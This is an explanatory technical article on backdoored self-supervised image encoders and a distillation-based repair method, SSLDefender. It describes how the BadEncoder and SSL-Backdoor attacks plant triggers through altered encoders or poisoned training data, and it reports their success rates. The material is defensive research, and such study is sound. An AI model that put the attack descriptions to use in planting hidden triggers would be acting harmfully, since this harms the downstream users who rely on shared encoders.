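# Knowledge distillation from a clean teacher encoder as a defence against poisoned self-supervised models

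## What are a poisoned encoder, a teacher and a student?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Organisations with large computing budgets train encoders on huge collections of unlabelled data and publish them, and other people build small classifiers on the features. A poisoned encoder has a hidden fault called a backdoor. It behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, classifiers that rely on the encoder assign the input to a class that the attacker chose in advance.

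Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers first used it to shrink large models and later to repair poisoned ones. In a typical repair, the student starts as the poisoned encoder, and the teacher is a copy that the defender believes is cleaner. After training, the student should match the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs and no longer react to the trigger. Most of the research concerns images.

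### Learning features without labels

Supervised training needs a label for every image. Self-supervised learning instead uses a task generated from the images alone. SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), is a standard example. For each image in a batch, the training program makes two altered copies, called views, by random cropping, blurring and similar operations. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images form negative pairs. The encoder computes features for each view, and a small network called the projection head maps those features to a vector z. Training pulls the vectors of a positive pair together and pushes those of negative pairs apart.

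The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, write the loss for a positive pair (i, j) in a batch of N images as

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over the other 2N − 1 views, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the nearest views dominate it. In a batch of 256 images, each view has one partner made from the same image and 510 views of other images, and the loss is small only if the partner is much closer than the rest. The formula uses no class labels, but visually similar images still end up near one another in feature space, which makes the features useful.

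Among related methods, BYOL uses only positive pairs. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch.

Someone who wants to recognise traffic signs can take a finished encoder, compute features for a modest number of labelled signs, and train a small network, called the downstream classifier, on those features. Jia and colleagues used a classifier with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) trained a single linear layer on 1 per cent of the labelled images. Classifiers this small depend almost entirely on the features. One encoder can also serve many classifiers, and a fault in it reaches all of them. Jia and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small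 photographs in ten classes, and reused it for the everyday objects of STL10, the 43 kinds of traffic sign in GTSRB and the house-number digits of SVHN.

### A backdoor in feature space

An attacker can tie a trigger directly to a label in a supervised classifier, because the network outputs labels. An encoder outputs only features, so the attacker instead makes the features of triggered inputs resemble those of the target class, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain in *SSLDefender*. Any downstream classifier that someone else later trains to recognise the target class will then assign triggered inputs to that class.

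In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between pairs of feature vectors from an encoder poisoned with Jia and colleagues' BadEncoder attack. The average was 0.27 for clean images and 0.99 for triggered images, so the encoder was returning nearly the same vector for triggered images whatever they showed.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues poisoned an encoder so that a trigger patch would make images look like Rottweilers to it, then trained a classifier with 1,000 classes on its features. The five classes that the classifier most often assigned to images with the patch were all dog breeds, including the Rottweiler and the Doberman. The trigger was therefore not tied to a single label, since it also caused images to be classified as similar breeds.

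### Poisoned data and altered encoders

An attacker can reach that region of feature space in two ways. One is to poison the training data, as Saha and colleagues did in an attack that later work calls SSL-Backdoor. They used ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training images in 100 categories. They pasted a small square patch onto some 650 of these images, which was half of one category and 0.5 per cent of the whole set. In this scenario, the attacker has no control over training and only posts the images on the web for someone's collection script to download.

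Saha and colleagues repeated the attack with ten pairs of trigger and target category. Of 4,950 triggered validation images, downstream classifiers wrongly assigned an average of 15 to the target category when they used clean BYOL encoders and 1,442 when they used poisoned ones. For MoCo v2, another contrastive method, the average rose from 23 to 461. Accuracy on clean images did not fall with either method.

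They hypothesize that because the patch looks much the same in every view, detecting it is an easy way for the network to bring two views together. Since the patch occurs only on images of the target category, the encoder would then learn it as a feature of that category. Two of their results fit this hypothesis. Jigsaw and RotNet, older methods that do not pull views together, produced only about 60 such errors each under the same attack. When the researchers put the patch in only one of the two views, the MoCo v2 figure fell from 461 to 52.

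Training data may produce a backdoor without an attacker. The web images in the Conceptual Captions dataset include a placeholder picture for images that are no longer available, and *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) suggests that models may learn it as a trigger. The researchers recovered trigger patterns from their own CLIP model and from a published OpenCLIP model trained on a related dataset. When pasted onto ImageNet test images, the patterns had success rates of 92.38 and 98.92 per cent. These results do not prove that the placeholder caused the weakness, but they are a reason not to assume that a published encoder is clean.

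BadEncoder takes the other route and leaves the training data alone. The attacker starts with a finished, clean encoder, alters it, and publishes the result, either as its original provider or as a third party who reposts someone else's model. The attack has two aims:

- Triggered inputs should have features like those of the target class. Jia and colleagues call this the effectiveness goal.
- Clean inputs should keep the features that the original clean encoder gave them. This is the utility goal, and it hides the attack, since downstream classifiers stay accurate.

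The table gives their results for an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10. "Attack success" is the share of triggered test images that the downstream classifier assigns to the target class.

| Downstream task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, poisoned encoder | Attack success, clean encoder | Attack success, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 81.84% | 82.27% | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| SVHN | 58.50% | 69.32% | 37.53% | 99.14% |
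| STL10 | 76.14% | 76.18% | 10.38% | 99.73% |

A user who tested only for accuracy would have no reason to reject the poisoned encoder, and on SVHN would prefer it. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to improve the features for SVHN's cluttered images. The attack needs the utility goal. When they dropped it, accuracy on STL10 fell to 50.08 per cent and attack success to 9.09 per cent, because the classifier no longer recognised the picture that stood for the target class.

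The choice of that picture matters for the same reason. The attack succeeded on 99.73 per cent of triggered images when one photograph of a truck served as the example of the target class, but on only 0.23 per cent with another. Jia and colleagues found that the attack works only if the downstream classifier labels the photograph correctly. Otherwise, the triggered images' features still cluster near the photograph's, but the classifier assigns them a different label.

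Altering the encoder gives a stronger backdoor than poisoning its training data. In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) measured average success rates on CIFAR10 encoders of 99.17 per cent for BadEncoder and 62.01 per cent for SSL-Backdoor, even after raising the proportion of poisoned data to strengthen SSL-Backdoor. Altering the encoder also leaves fewer remedies. Someone who trains an encoder can search the training images for poisoned ones and start again, as Tejankar and colleagues do, but someone who downloads an altered encoder has no poisoned images to search for and has to repair the network itself.

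### Teacher and student

Distillation began as a way to compress neural networks. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work from 2006 and 2014 in which a large network, or a group of networks, taught a smaller student. The teacher is frozen, meaning its parameters do not change. At each training step, both networks process the same input, and the training program adjusts the student to bring its output closer to the teacher's.

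For classifiers, the output in question is usually a set of class probabilities. Encoders have no classes, and *CompRess* (2020) notes that standard compression techniques do not carry over directly, since they rely on the outputs of supervised training or on a supervised term in the loss. The simplest substitute is to compare feature vectors. For clean inputs x₁ to xₙ, student f_S and teacher f_T, the loss is

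$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f_S(x_i),\, f_T(x_i)\big)$$

where D is some distance, for instance the squared difference between the two vectors or one minus their cosine similarity. No label appears anywhere. *CompRess* itself compares neighbourhoods: it measures how similar an image is to a set of anchor images, converts those similarities into probabilities, and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Saha and colleagues chose it for their own distillation defence because it performed better than direct comparison of features.

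In a repair, the student often has the same architecture as the teacher, and the important result is which of the teacher's or its own earlier behaviours the student no longer has. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned supervised classifier on a little clean data, then used the result as the teacher and the original poisoned network as the student. Han and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues applied the same arrangement to encoders. The "clean teacher" is therefore often a fine-tuned copy of the suspect encoder, and Zhang and colleagues call theirs only relatively clean. Their method, distillation-guided unlearning, combines a clean-matching term like the one in the formula above with an unlearning term that makes the student treat triggered and clean inputs alike.

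The clean-matching term has the same form as BadEncoder's utility goal. Attacker and defender both change an encoder's response to the trigger while keeping its features on clean inputs close to those of a reference encoder. The attacker can use the real clean encoder as the reference, but the defender must find a substitute.

### What the defender has

Defences usually assume that the defender has the encoder, which may or may not be poisoned, and a small set of trusted images, called the clean set, normally without labels. Han and colleagues allow 5 per cent of the clean pre-training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR10. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, and Han and colleagues also assume that the proportion of poisoned data is unknown. Tejankar and colleagues' filtering method needs no trusted images but does need the full training set.

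A defender who does not have the trigger cannot show the student triggered images and correct its response. The defence has to reconstruct something that acts like the trigger, or work without one. The defender also cannot directly check whether the repair worked, because that requires stamping the trigger on test images. Researchers can do this and publish success rates because they planted the backdoor themselves.

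### Accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers judge a repair by two measurements on a downstream classifier. Accuracy (ACC) is the share of clean test images that the classifier labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. A good repair lowers ASR a lot and ACC very little.

ASR has two definitions, which differ in the images they count. The formula of Han and colleagues covers every test image:

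$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i \odot \Delta) = y_t\big]$$

Here f is the downstream classifier, x_i ⊙ Δ is image i with the trigger Δ stamped on it, y_t is the target class, and the bracketed condition counts as 1 when true and 0 when false. Jia and colleagues count in the same way. If the target class is "truck" and the test set has ten classes of equal size, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger still scores 10 per cent, because it labels the real trucks as trucks. Tejankar and colleagues leave out the images that belong to the target class, so the same classifier would score 0. Of 5,000 validation images in 100 categories, they count the 4,950 from the other 99.

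If p is the share of test images that belong to the target class, and r is the share of those that the classifier still recognises with the trigger on them, the two versions are related by

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = p\,r + (1-p)\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{others}}$$

With ten equal classes and r = 1, an ASR of 20 per cent over all images corresponds to 11.1 per cent over images from the nine non-target classes. The gap hardly matters for an undefended encoder with an ASR near 100 per cent, but papers compare repairs at low ASRs, where it can exceed the differences between methods.

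Papers do not always make clear which version of ASR they use. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues define it as the proportion of triggered samples "misclassified" as the target. This suggests the narrower count, since a truck labelled "truck" is not misclassified, but neither gives a formula. Even with a formula, the count may be unclear. One repaired encoder in Han and colleagues' tables has an ASR of 1.81 per cent on STL10, which has ten classes. If the classes are of equal size and the count covers all images, the classifier recognised at most 18 per cent of the triggered images from the target class, although it labelled 70.55 per cent of clean images correctly. Either the trigger badly disrupts recognition of that class or the calculation left those images out. Saha and colleagues report the number of false positives rather than a percentage. Their 1,442 false positives for BYOL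 come to about 29 per cent by Tejankar and colleagues' method of counting.

A clean encoder's ASR is a better baseline than zero for judging a defence. In the table above it is 10.38 per cent on STL10, close to the 10 per cent that the arithmetic predicts, and 37.53 per cent on SVHN, where the target is the most common digit. Some triggers also resemble the target class. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports that the triggers of one attack, BLTO, reach an ASR of 80 to 90 per cent on encoders with no backdoor training, and it adjusts its figures by the clean encoder's score for that reason. Repairing an encoder can't be expected to bring the ASR of such a trigger close to zero.

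## How does distillation-guided unlearning work, step by step?

Zhang and colleagues published distillation-guided unlearning in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* (vol. 20, 2025). Their defence, SSLDefender, has two stages. The first, trigger recovery, searches for a pattern that affects the encoder in the same way as the attacker's unknown trigger. The second uses that pattern to train the student.

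### Searching for a trigger without labels

To recover a trigger from a supervised classifier, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign other images to a given class, and repeats the search for every class. A class that needs a much smaller pattern than the rest is probably the attacker's target. An encoder has no classes, so the search needs a different goal.

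*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) identifies a backdoor by the near-identical features that a poisoned encoder gives to triggered images. The paper compares a clean and a poisoned encoder by the average cosine similarity among their features for 1,024 CIFAR10 images.

| Encoder | Similarity without trigger | Similarity with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
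| Poisoned | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

The trigger barely affects how the clean encoder separates images, so the likeness comes from the backdoor and not from the pattern itself. A defender who does not know the trigger can therefore look for a pattern that makes the features of different images alike. Zhang and colleagues use the same measure. For a batch of B clean images, an encoder F and a candidate pattern Δ, the average similarity is

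$$s(\Delta) = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{p=1}^{B}\sum_{q=1}^{B} \cos\Big(F(\mathrm{Mix}(x_p,\Delta)),\; F(\mathrm{Mix}(x_q,\Delta))\Big)$$

where Mix(x, Δ) is image x with the pattern on it. In a batch of 256 images, the sum has 65,536 terms. The encoder's parameters stay fixed during the search. At each step, the program places the current pattern on the batch, computes the features, and alters the pattern in the direction that raises s.

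A high s is not enough by itself, because a pattern that covers the whole picture makes all the images identical, and any encoder, clean or poisoned, then reaches s = 1. Feng and colleagues avoid this by making the pattern as small as possible while keeping the similarity above a threshold. They had observed that a small change is enough to push an image into the crowded region of a poisoned encoder's feature space, whereas a clean encoder needs a larger change to produce features that similar. SSLDefender's loss has no term for the pattern's size. The Mix operation presumably limits it, but the paper does not say how.

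The recovered pattern may look like the attacker's trigger, but it doesn't need to. BadEncoder's default trigger is a white square, and *UNICORN* (2023) describes a recovery method that found a similar patch in the bottom right corner, where the attack had put the original. Zhang and colleagues want a pattern that has the same effect on the encoder, because the second stage will train the student against that effect.

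### Mutual information as an aid to the search

A poisoned network usually responds to many patterns besides the one the attacker used. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a 3 × 3 pixel trigger in a CIFAR10 classifier and repeatedly tried to recover it from different random starting points. The recovered triggers formed a continuous range, and many worked better than the original. A defender who recovers a single pattern may therefore get one very different from the real trigger.

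For 51 black-and-white triggers, they retrained the poisoned classifier on correctly labelled images that carried a recovered pattern, then tested it with the original trigger. With a single recovered pattern, the attack success rate after retraining was between 2.4 and 51.4 per cent, compared with between 1.2 and 5.9 per cent when they drew patterns from a whole recovered range.

To get a range, Qiao and colleagues train a generator, a small network that turns random noise into trigger patterns. The risk is that the generator ignores the noise and produces one successful pattern every time. Mutual information provides a way to penalise that. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

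$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

H(X) is the entropy of the pattern X, a measure of its uncertainty, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the noise Z is known. Suppose the noise has four equally likely values. If the generator makes a different pattern from each, the pattern has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the noise removes all of it, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If the generator makes the same pattern from all four, there is no uncertainty to remove, so the mutual information is 0. Training the generator to raise mutual information therefore pushes it to make more varied patterns.

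Patterns with many pixels have far too many possible values for anyone to calculate the entropy directly. The usual substitute, from *MINE* (2018), is a second network called the statistics network, T. It receives pairs made up of a pattern and a noise vector. In some pairs the noise is the one that produced the pattern, and in others it is unrelated. The quantity

$$\hat I_T = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{unrelated}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

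is never more than the true mutual information, apart from sampling error. Training T to score matched pairs high and unrelated pairs low brings the estimate closer to the true value.

SSLDefender combines this estimate with the similarity measure. It uses several generators G₁ to Gₙ, each with its own threshold ε between 0 and 1. A generator has to produce patterns whose average similarity reaches its threshold, and beyond that point training rewards only variety. The scheme comes from Qiao and colleagues, who used the classifier's probability for the target class where SSLDefender uses similarity. Their version needs a target class and this one does not. With δ for the noise, δ′ for an independent sample of it and η for the weight on mutual information, the loss is meant to be

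$$L_{\text{recovery}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \varepsilon_i - s(\Delta_i)\big) - \eta\, \hat I_{T_i}\big(G_i(\delta);\, \delta'\big)\Big]$$

If the threshold is 0.9, the penalty is 0.4 for a pattern with a similarity of 0.5 and zero for one with a similarity of 0.95.

Instead of s, Zhang and colleagues' formula uses a quantity they defined earlier as the negative of the average similarity. As printed, it gives the pattern at 0.95 a penalty of 1.85 and the pattern at 0.5 a penalty of 1.4, so the search would move away from the patterns it is supposed to find. Zhang and colleagues describe maximising similarity in both their text and their diagram, and the corresponding quantity in Qiao and colleagues' formula is high when a trigger works. The sign is most likely a misprint, but anyone who implements the method from the paper has to correct it.

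The paper also does not specify the number of generators, the size of η, or how the generators' patterns become the single Δ used in the second stage. The last omission affects the argument for mutual information. Qiao and colleagues draw new patterns at every step of retraining, so variety helps them cover the original trigger. SSLDefender's listed algorithm adds one recovered pattern to every image in the clean set. If the actual code does the same, most of the variety is lost before the student's training begins, and mutual information can help only by leading the search to a better pattern. Zhang and colleagues do justify it as a way to make the search quicker and more effective. In their timings, 50 epochs of recovery took 62.90 seconds with mutual information and 54.05 without, so any gain in speed would have to come from needing fewer epochs.

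### Training the student

The student starts as the poisoned encoder, and the teacher is a copy fine-tuned on the clean set. Zhang and colleagues do not specify the loss or the number of epochs for that fine-tuning. One step of the student's training goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of clean images and makes a second version of each with the recovered pattern on it.
2. The student computes features for both versions. The teacher computes features for the clean version only.
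3. The program measures the distance between the student's triggered and clean features, and the distance between the student's and the teacher's clean features.
4. It adds the two distances with weights α and β and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the sum.

If S_clean and S_trig stand for the student's two sets of features and T_clean for the teacher's, the loss is

$$L = \alpha\, SW_2(S_{\text{clean}}, S_{\text{trig}}) + \beta\, SW_2(S_{\text{clean}}, T_{\text{clean}})$$

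The first part is the unlearning term and the second is the clean-matching term. SW₂ is the sliced Wasserstein-2 distance.

### The sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures the least effort needed to turn one set of points into another, as if they were piles of earth. In the Wasserstein-2 version, the effort of moving a point is the square of the distance it travels.

On a line, the cheapest plan is easy to find: sort both sets and pair the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. Then average the squared differences and take the square root. Suppose that three clean images have the one-dimensional features 0, 1 and 2, and that the backdoor sends all three to 5 when they carry the trigger. The sorted pairs are (0, 5), (1, 5) and (2, 5), so

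$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{5^2 + 4^2 + 3^2}{3}} = \sqrt{\frac{50}{3}} \approx 4.08$$

Real feature vectors contain hundreds of numbers and have no natural order. Kolouri, Nadjahi and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, say that calculating the distance exactly in several dimensions is intractable in general. Slicing replaces this calculation with many one-dimensional problems, which are easy to solve. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) defines the sliced distance through an average of these problems over all directions.

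In practice, the program picks M random directions. For each direction it projects every feature vector onto a line, which leaves one number per image. It sorts the numbers from each set and compares them in order. If a and b are the two sets of n projected values for direction m, and subscripts in brackets mark sorted positions, then

$$SW_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a^{m}_{(i)} - b^{m}_{(i)}\big)^2}$$

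The drawback, as Kolouri and colleagues explain, is that a randomly chosen direction in a space of many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular direction of interest. With 512 numbers per feature vector, about 98 per cent of random directions are within six degrees of a right angle to that direction. If the triggered features differ from the clean ones mainly along one direction, most projections show little of the difference, so a reliable estimate needs many projections. Kolouri and colleagues also describe a "max-sliced" version that looks for the direction in which the two sets differ most. Zhang and colleagues use the averaged version and do not report M.

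### What each term requires of the student

The one-dimensional example shows how the two terms work together. The teacher's clean features for images A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2 throughout. The table gives the unweighted distances for five possible states of the student, with features listed in the same order.

| State of the student | Clean features | Triggered features | Unlearning distance | Clean-matching distance |
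|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before training | 0, 1, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 4.08 | 0 |
| Triggered images moved to the middle | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| All images moved to the trigger's position | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 4.08 |
| Repaired | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered features in the wrong order | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unlearning term requires the student to move triggered images away from the target class and to make them distinguishable from one another again, as they were before BadEncoder. At 1, 1, 1 the triggered images are in the centre of the clean features, but the distance is still 0.82 because the clean features are spread out and the triggered ones are not.

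Both sets of features in the unlearning term come from the student, so training can shrink the distance by moving either one. A student that gives every image the same features reduces the distance to zero but is useless. The clean-matching term prevents this because the teacher's features are still spread over 0, 1 and 2. Zhang and colleagues introduced the teacher because they expected that pulling the two sets together would also shift the clean features. When they dropped the clean-matching term, accuracy fell by around 8 points.

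The weights α and β set the balance between the terms. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, moving all the clean features in the poisoned student by 0.1 towards the trigger lowers the unlearning term by about 0.098 and raises the weighted clean-matching term by only 0.05. The clean features would therefore begin to drift, and matching the teacher could fully restore them only after the triggered features had joined them. If β were larger than α, the clean features would stay in place. Training can still bring both terms to zero in the toy example, but a real network uses the same parameters for clean and triggered images, so training may end in a compromise between the terms.

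The wrong-order case in the table shows a limit of comparing whole sets. Sorting discards which image produced which value, so both distances are zero even though image A with the trigger now has the clean features of image C. Zhang and colleagues describe aligning the triggered and clean versions "of the same sample", but a sliced Wasserstein distance does not enforce that pairing. An image-by-image comparison would give a distance of about 1.41 here.

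For clean images the problem is probably small, because the student and the teacher start as near copies and their features sort in nearly the same order. The student's features for triggered images start bunched together, with little to distinguish one image from another, so the student could spread them out again and still confuse some of them. This confusion would lower accuracy on triggered images, measured against their true labels, but a triggered cat image classified as a dog would increase ASR only if "dog" is the target class.

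### Settings and cost

The researchers give SSLDefender 5 per cent of the clean data, drawn at random from the test set. If the percentage refers to the test set, that is 500 images for CIFAR10, a fifth of what Han and colleagues allow. The student trains with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting parameters a batch at a time, for 500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 256. With 500 images, that is only about 1,000 updates. The paper sets a "loss term", apparently β, to 0.5 and does not give α.

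Zhang and colleagues timed each part of the defence against BadEncoder on CIFAR10, using a desktop computer with one NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4070 Ti graphics card.

| Procedure | Epochs | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 100 | 56.51 |
| Trigger recovery with mutual information | 50 | 62.90 |
| Unlearning | 100 | 111.51 |
| Both stages of SSLDefender | 50 + 100 | 174.41 |
| Retraining the encoder | 100 | 1,601.36 |

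They conclude that SSLDefender is nearly ten times as efficient as retraining. The ratio depends on the number of epochs. At the same speed, the 500 epochs they report elsewhere would bring SSLDefender's time to about 620 seconds, although an encoder trained from scratch may also need more than 100 epochs. SSLDefender's total time is exactly the sum of its recovery and unlearning times, so either the unlearning time includes fine-tuning the teacher or the comparison omits that step. Even so, the defence takes minutes on ordinary hardware.

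### Does the recovered pattern matter?

The second stage can run with any pattern, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether recovering the trigger helps. They repaired the same encoder, backdoored by BadEncoder, using three arbitrary patterns in place of the recovered one. They describe these patterns as structurally similar to it.

| Pattern used for unlearning | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.20% | 98.99% |
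| Arbitrary pattern 1 | 83.77% | 41.44% |
| Arbitrary pattern 2 | 83.75% | 51.25% |
| Arbitrary pattern 3 | 84.27% | 77.44% |
| Recovered pattern | 84.08% | 1.89% |

The recovered pattern evidently activated the backdoor in a way the others did not, which gave the unlearning term something to correct. If an arbitrary pattern leaves the features almost unchanged, the unlearning term is small from the start and the student learns little from it. The recovered pattern's better result did not come from damaging the encoder more, since accuracy was nearly the same in every case.

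The arbitrary patterns still lowered ASR by 22 to 58 points. Part of that drop may come from the clean-matching term, which alone lowered ASR from 98.92 to 65.27 per cent on a different BadEncoder encoder. Training against any patch may also make a network less sensitive to patches in general, though that would not explain why the reductions differ by as much as 36 points across the three patterns. The test covers one attack and three patterns, which is enough to show that the choice of pattern matters a great deal, but not how closely a pattern must resemble the real trigger.

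In another test, Zhang and colleagues compared their recovery method with DECREE, Feng and colleagues' detector, which runs its own search for a trigger pattern. They first adjusted DECREE's threshold so that it would keep improving its pattern after it had enough evidence to classify the encoder as poisoned. Unlearning with DECREE's pattern left an attack success rate (ASR) of 35.23 per cent, compared with 1.86 per cent for SSLDefender's. They attribute the difference to mutual information.

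The figures in that comparison come from different encoders. The undefended accuracy of 67.04 per cent matches the researchers' result for an STL10 encoder trained with SimCLR, but SSLDefender's 73.50 per cent matches their result for one trained with BYOL. Their main results list SSLDefender on the SimCLR encoder at 67.39 per cent accuracy and 1.95 per cent ASR. With those figures, the advantage in ASR remains about as large, but the accuracy gain shrinks from the reported 6.46 points to 0.35. It is also uncertain whether mutual information deserves the credit. DECREE as published keeps its pattern as small as possible and has no generator, so if the researchers ran it in that form, the two searches differed in several ways at once.

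## Why does matching the teacher on clean inputs protect accuracy?

Unlearning a backdoor can also remove useful clean features. Zhang and colleagues call this loss "over-forgetting". It happens because training can shrink the unlearning term by moving the clean features as well as the triggered ones.

### How the unlearning term damages clean features

In the earlier example, the clean images A, B and C have the features 0, 1 and 2, and the trigger sends all three to 5. Suppose that training used the unlearning term alone and that features could move freely. The term pulls equally hard on the clean and triggered features of each image, so they would meet halfway, at 2.5 for A, 3 for B and 3.5 for C. The trigger would no longer have any effect, but the clean features would have moved by 2 on average, and the gaps between them would have halved.

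In the extreme case, the encoder gives every image the same features and the term falls to zero. Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model, has the same problem. Ideally, the result looks like a model that never had the data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) points out that a procedure could meet a formal version of this standard by returning the same distribution of models whatever its input. The paper therefore also requires the procedure to leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to forget. A similar problem arises for classifiers trained to ignore small changes to an image. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) observes that a constant function becomes the best solution if the required tolerance is extremely large.

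The repair method in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) also pastes a recovered trigger onto clean images, but it trains the classifier to give those images their true labels. The labels rule out a constant output, because a classifier that gave every image the same answer would get most of them wrong and have a high loss. Someone defending an encoder usually has no labels, so they have to use the teacher's features to rule out a constant output.

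The clean-matching term makes a constant output costly. A student that outputs 1 for everything is at a distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(0-1)^2 + (1-1)^2 + (2-1)^2}{3}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{3}} \approx 0.82$$

from a teacher with the features 0, 1 and 2. No other constant does better, because 1 is the teacher's average and any other value adds to the distance. The minimum cost of a constant output is therefore the standard deviation of the teacher's features. A teacher that spreads its images widely gives strong protection against collapse, and one that bunches them together gives little.

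A student that has already collapsed can recover, but only if its clean and triggered features spread together. With the weights from the earlier example, α = 1 for unlearning and β = 0.5 for clean matching, the collapsed student's total loss is 0.41. If training spreads the clean features slightly, to 0.9, 1 and 1.1, and leaves the triggered ones at 1, the loss rises to 0.45, because the new unlearning distance outweighs the better match with the teacher. If the triggered features spread in the same way, the loss falls to 0.37. In practice they probably would, since a triggered image shares most of its content with the clean original, and a network that learns to separate clean images will usually separate their triggered copies too.

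Most practical unlearning methods have a similar two-part loss. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) writes the general form as a forget objective plus a weighted retain objective, which covers everything the model should still know. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) also uses the word "over-forgetting", for the damage from gradient ascent, which deliberately makes a model worse on the data it should forget. The remedy is again an added loss on the retained data.

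### From nearby features to unchanged labels

Penalising collapse protects accuracy only weakly. The clean-matching term can protect it better, because a downstream classifier that works on the teacher's features must also work on features that are close enough to them. The required closeness can be quantified.

For one clean image, let u be the teacher's feature vector and v the student's. A downstream classifier g turns a feature vector into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose its scores change by at most K for each unit of change in the features:

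$$\lVert g(u) - g(v) \rVert \le K\, \lVert u - v \rVert$$

K is called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose also that on the teacher's features the top class leads the runner-up by m. For the label to change, some other class has to close that lead. The smallest change in the scores that can do so lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the rival's by m/2, which is a total change of

$$\sqrt{(m/2)^2 + (m/2)^2} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

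Since the scores change by at most K times the distance between the features, the label cannot change as long as

$$\lVert u - v \rVert < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this inequality for changes to an input's pixels, with K describing the whole network. Here it is applied to changes in the features, so K describes only the downstream classifier. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the guarantee is tight, so m and K alone cannot guarantee a larger safe distance.

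For example, a classifier might read the single feature f and give "cat" a score of −f and "dog" a score of f − 1. It would switch from cat to dog at f = 0.5. When f changes by 1, both scores change by 1, so K = √2. The table applies the bound to the teacher's three images and then tests the student that outputs 1 for everything.

| Image | Teacher's feature | Label | Lead m | Safe distance | Distance to the constant student | New label |
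|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | cat | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | dog |
| B | 1 | dog | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | dog |
| C | 2 | dog | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | dog |

Only image A has moved further than its safe distance, and only its label changes. Image C has moved just as far, but it had a larger lead and therefore a larger safe distance.

Training controls the average distance between student and teacher, not the distance for each image. If the mean squared distance is D, the share of images whose features have moved by r or more can be at most D/r², since a larger share would push the average above D. With D = 0.01 and r = 0.5, that is 4 per cent. If 90 per cent of clean images have a safe distance of at least 0.5, at least 86 per cent keep the label that the teacher's features gave them. A small matching loss therefore limits the fall in accuracy, and training for it requires no labels. The limit applies to every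 downstream classifier with reasonable leads and a moderate K, including classifiers for tasks the defender doesn't know about.

The lead is only meaningful relative to K. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten multiplies every lead by ten, but K grows by the same factor, so the safe distance doesn't change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with a built-in limit on K, makes this point about robustness in general. K is also hard to calculate for a deep network. In one test on a network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed an upper limit about 40 times their estimate of the true constant. The problem is smaller for a downstream classifier because it has only a few layers. If it is a single linear layer, the distance to the boundary with each rival class is exactly the lead over that class divided by the length of the difference between the two classes'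 weight vectors.

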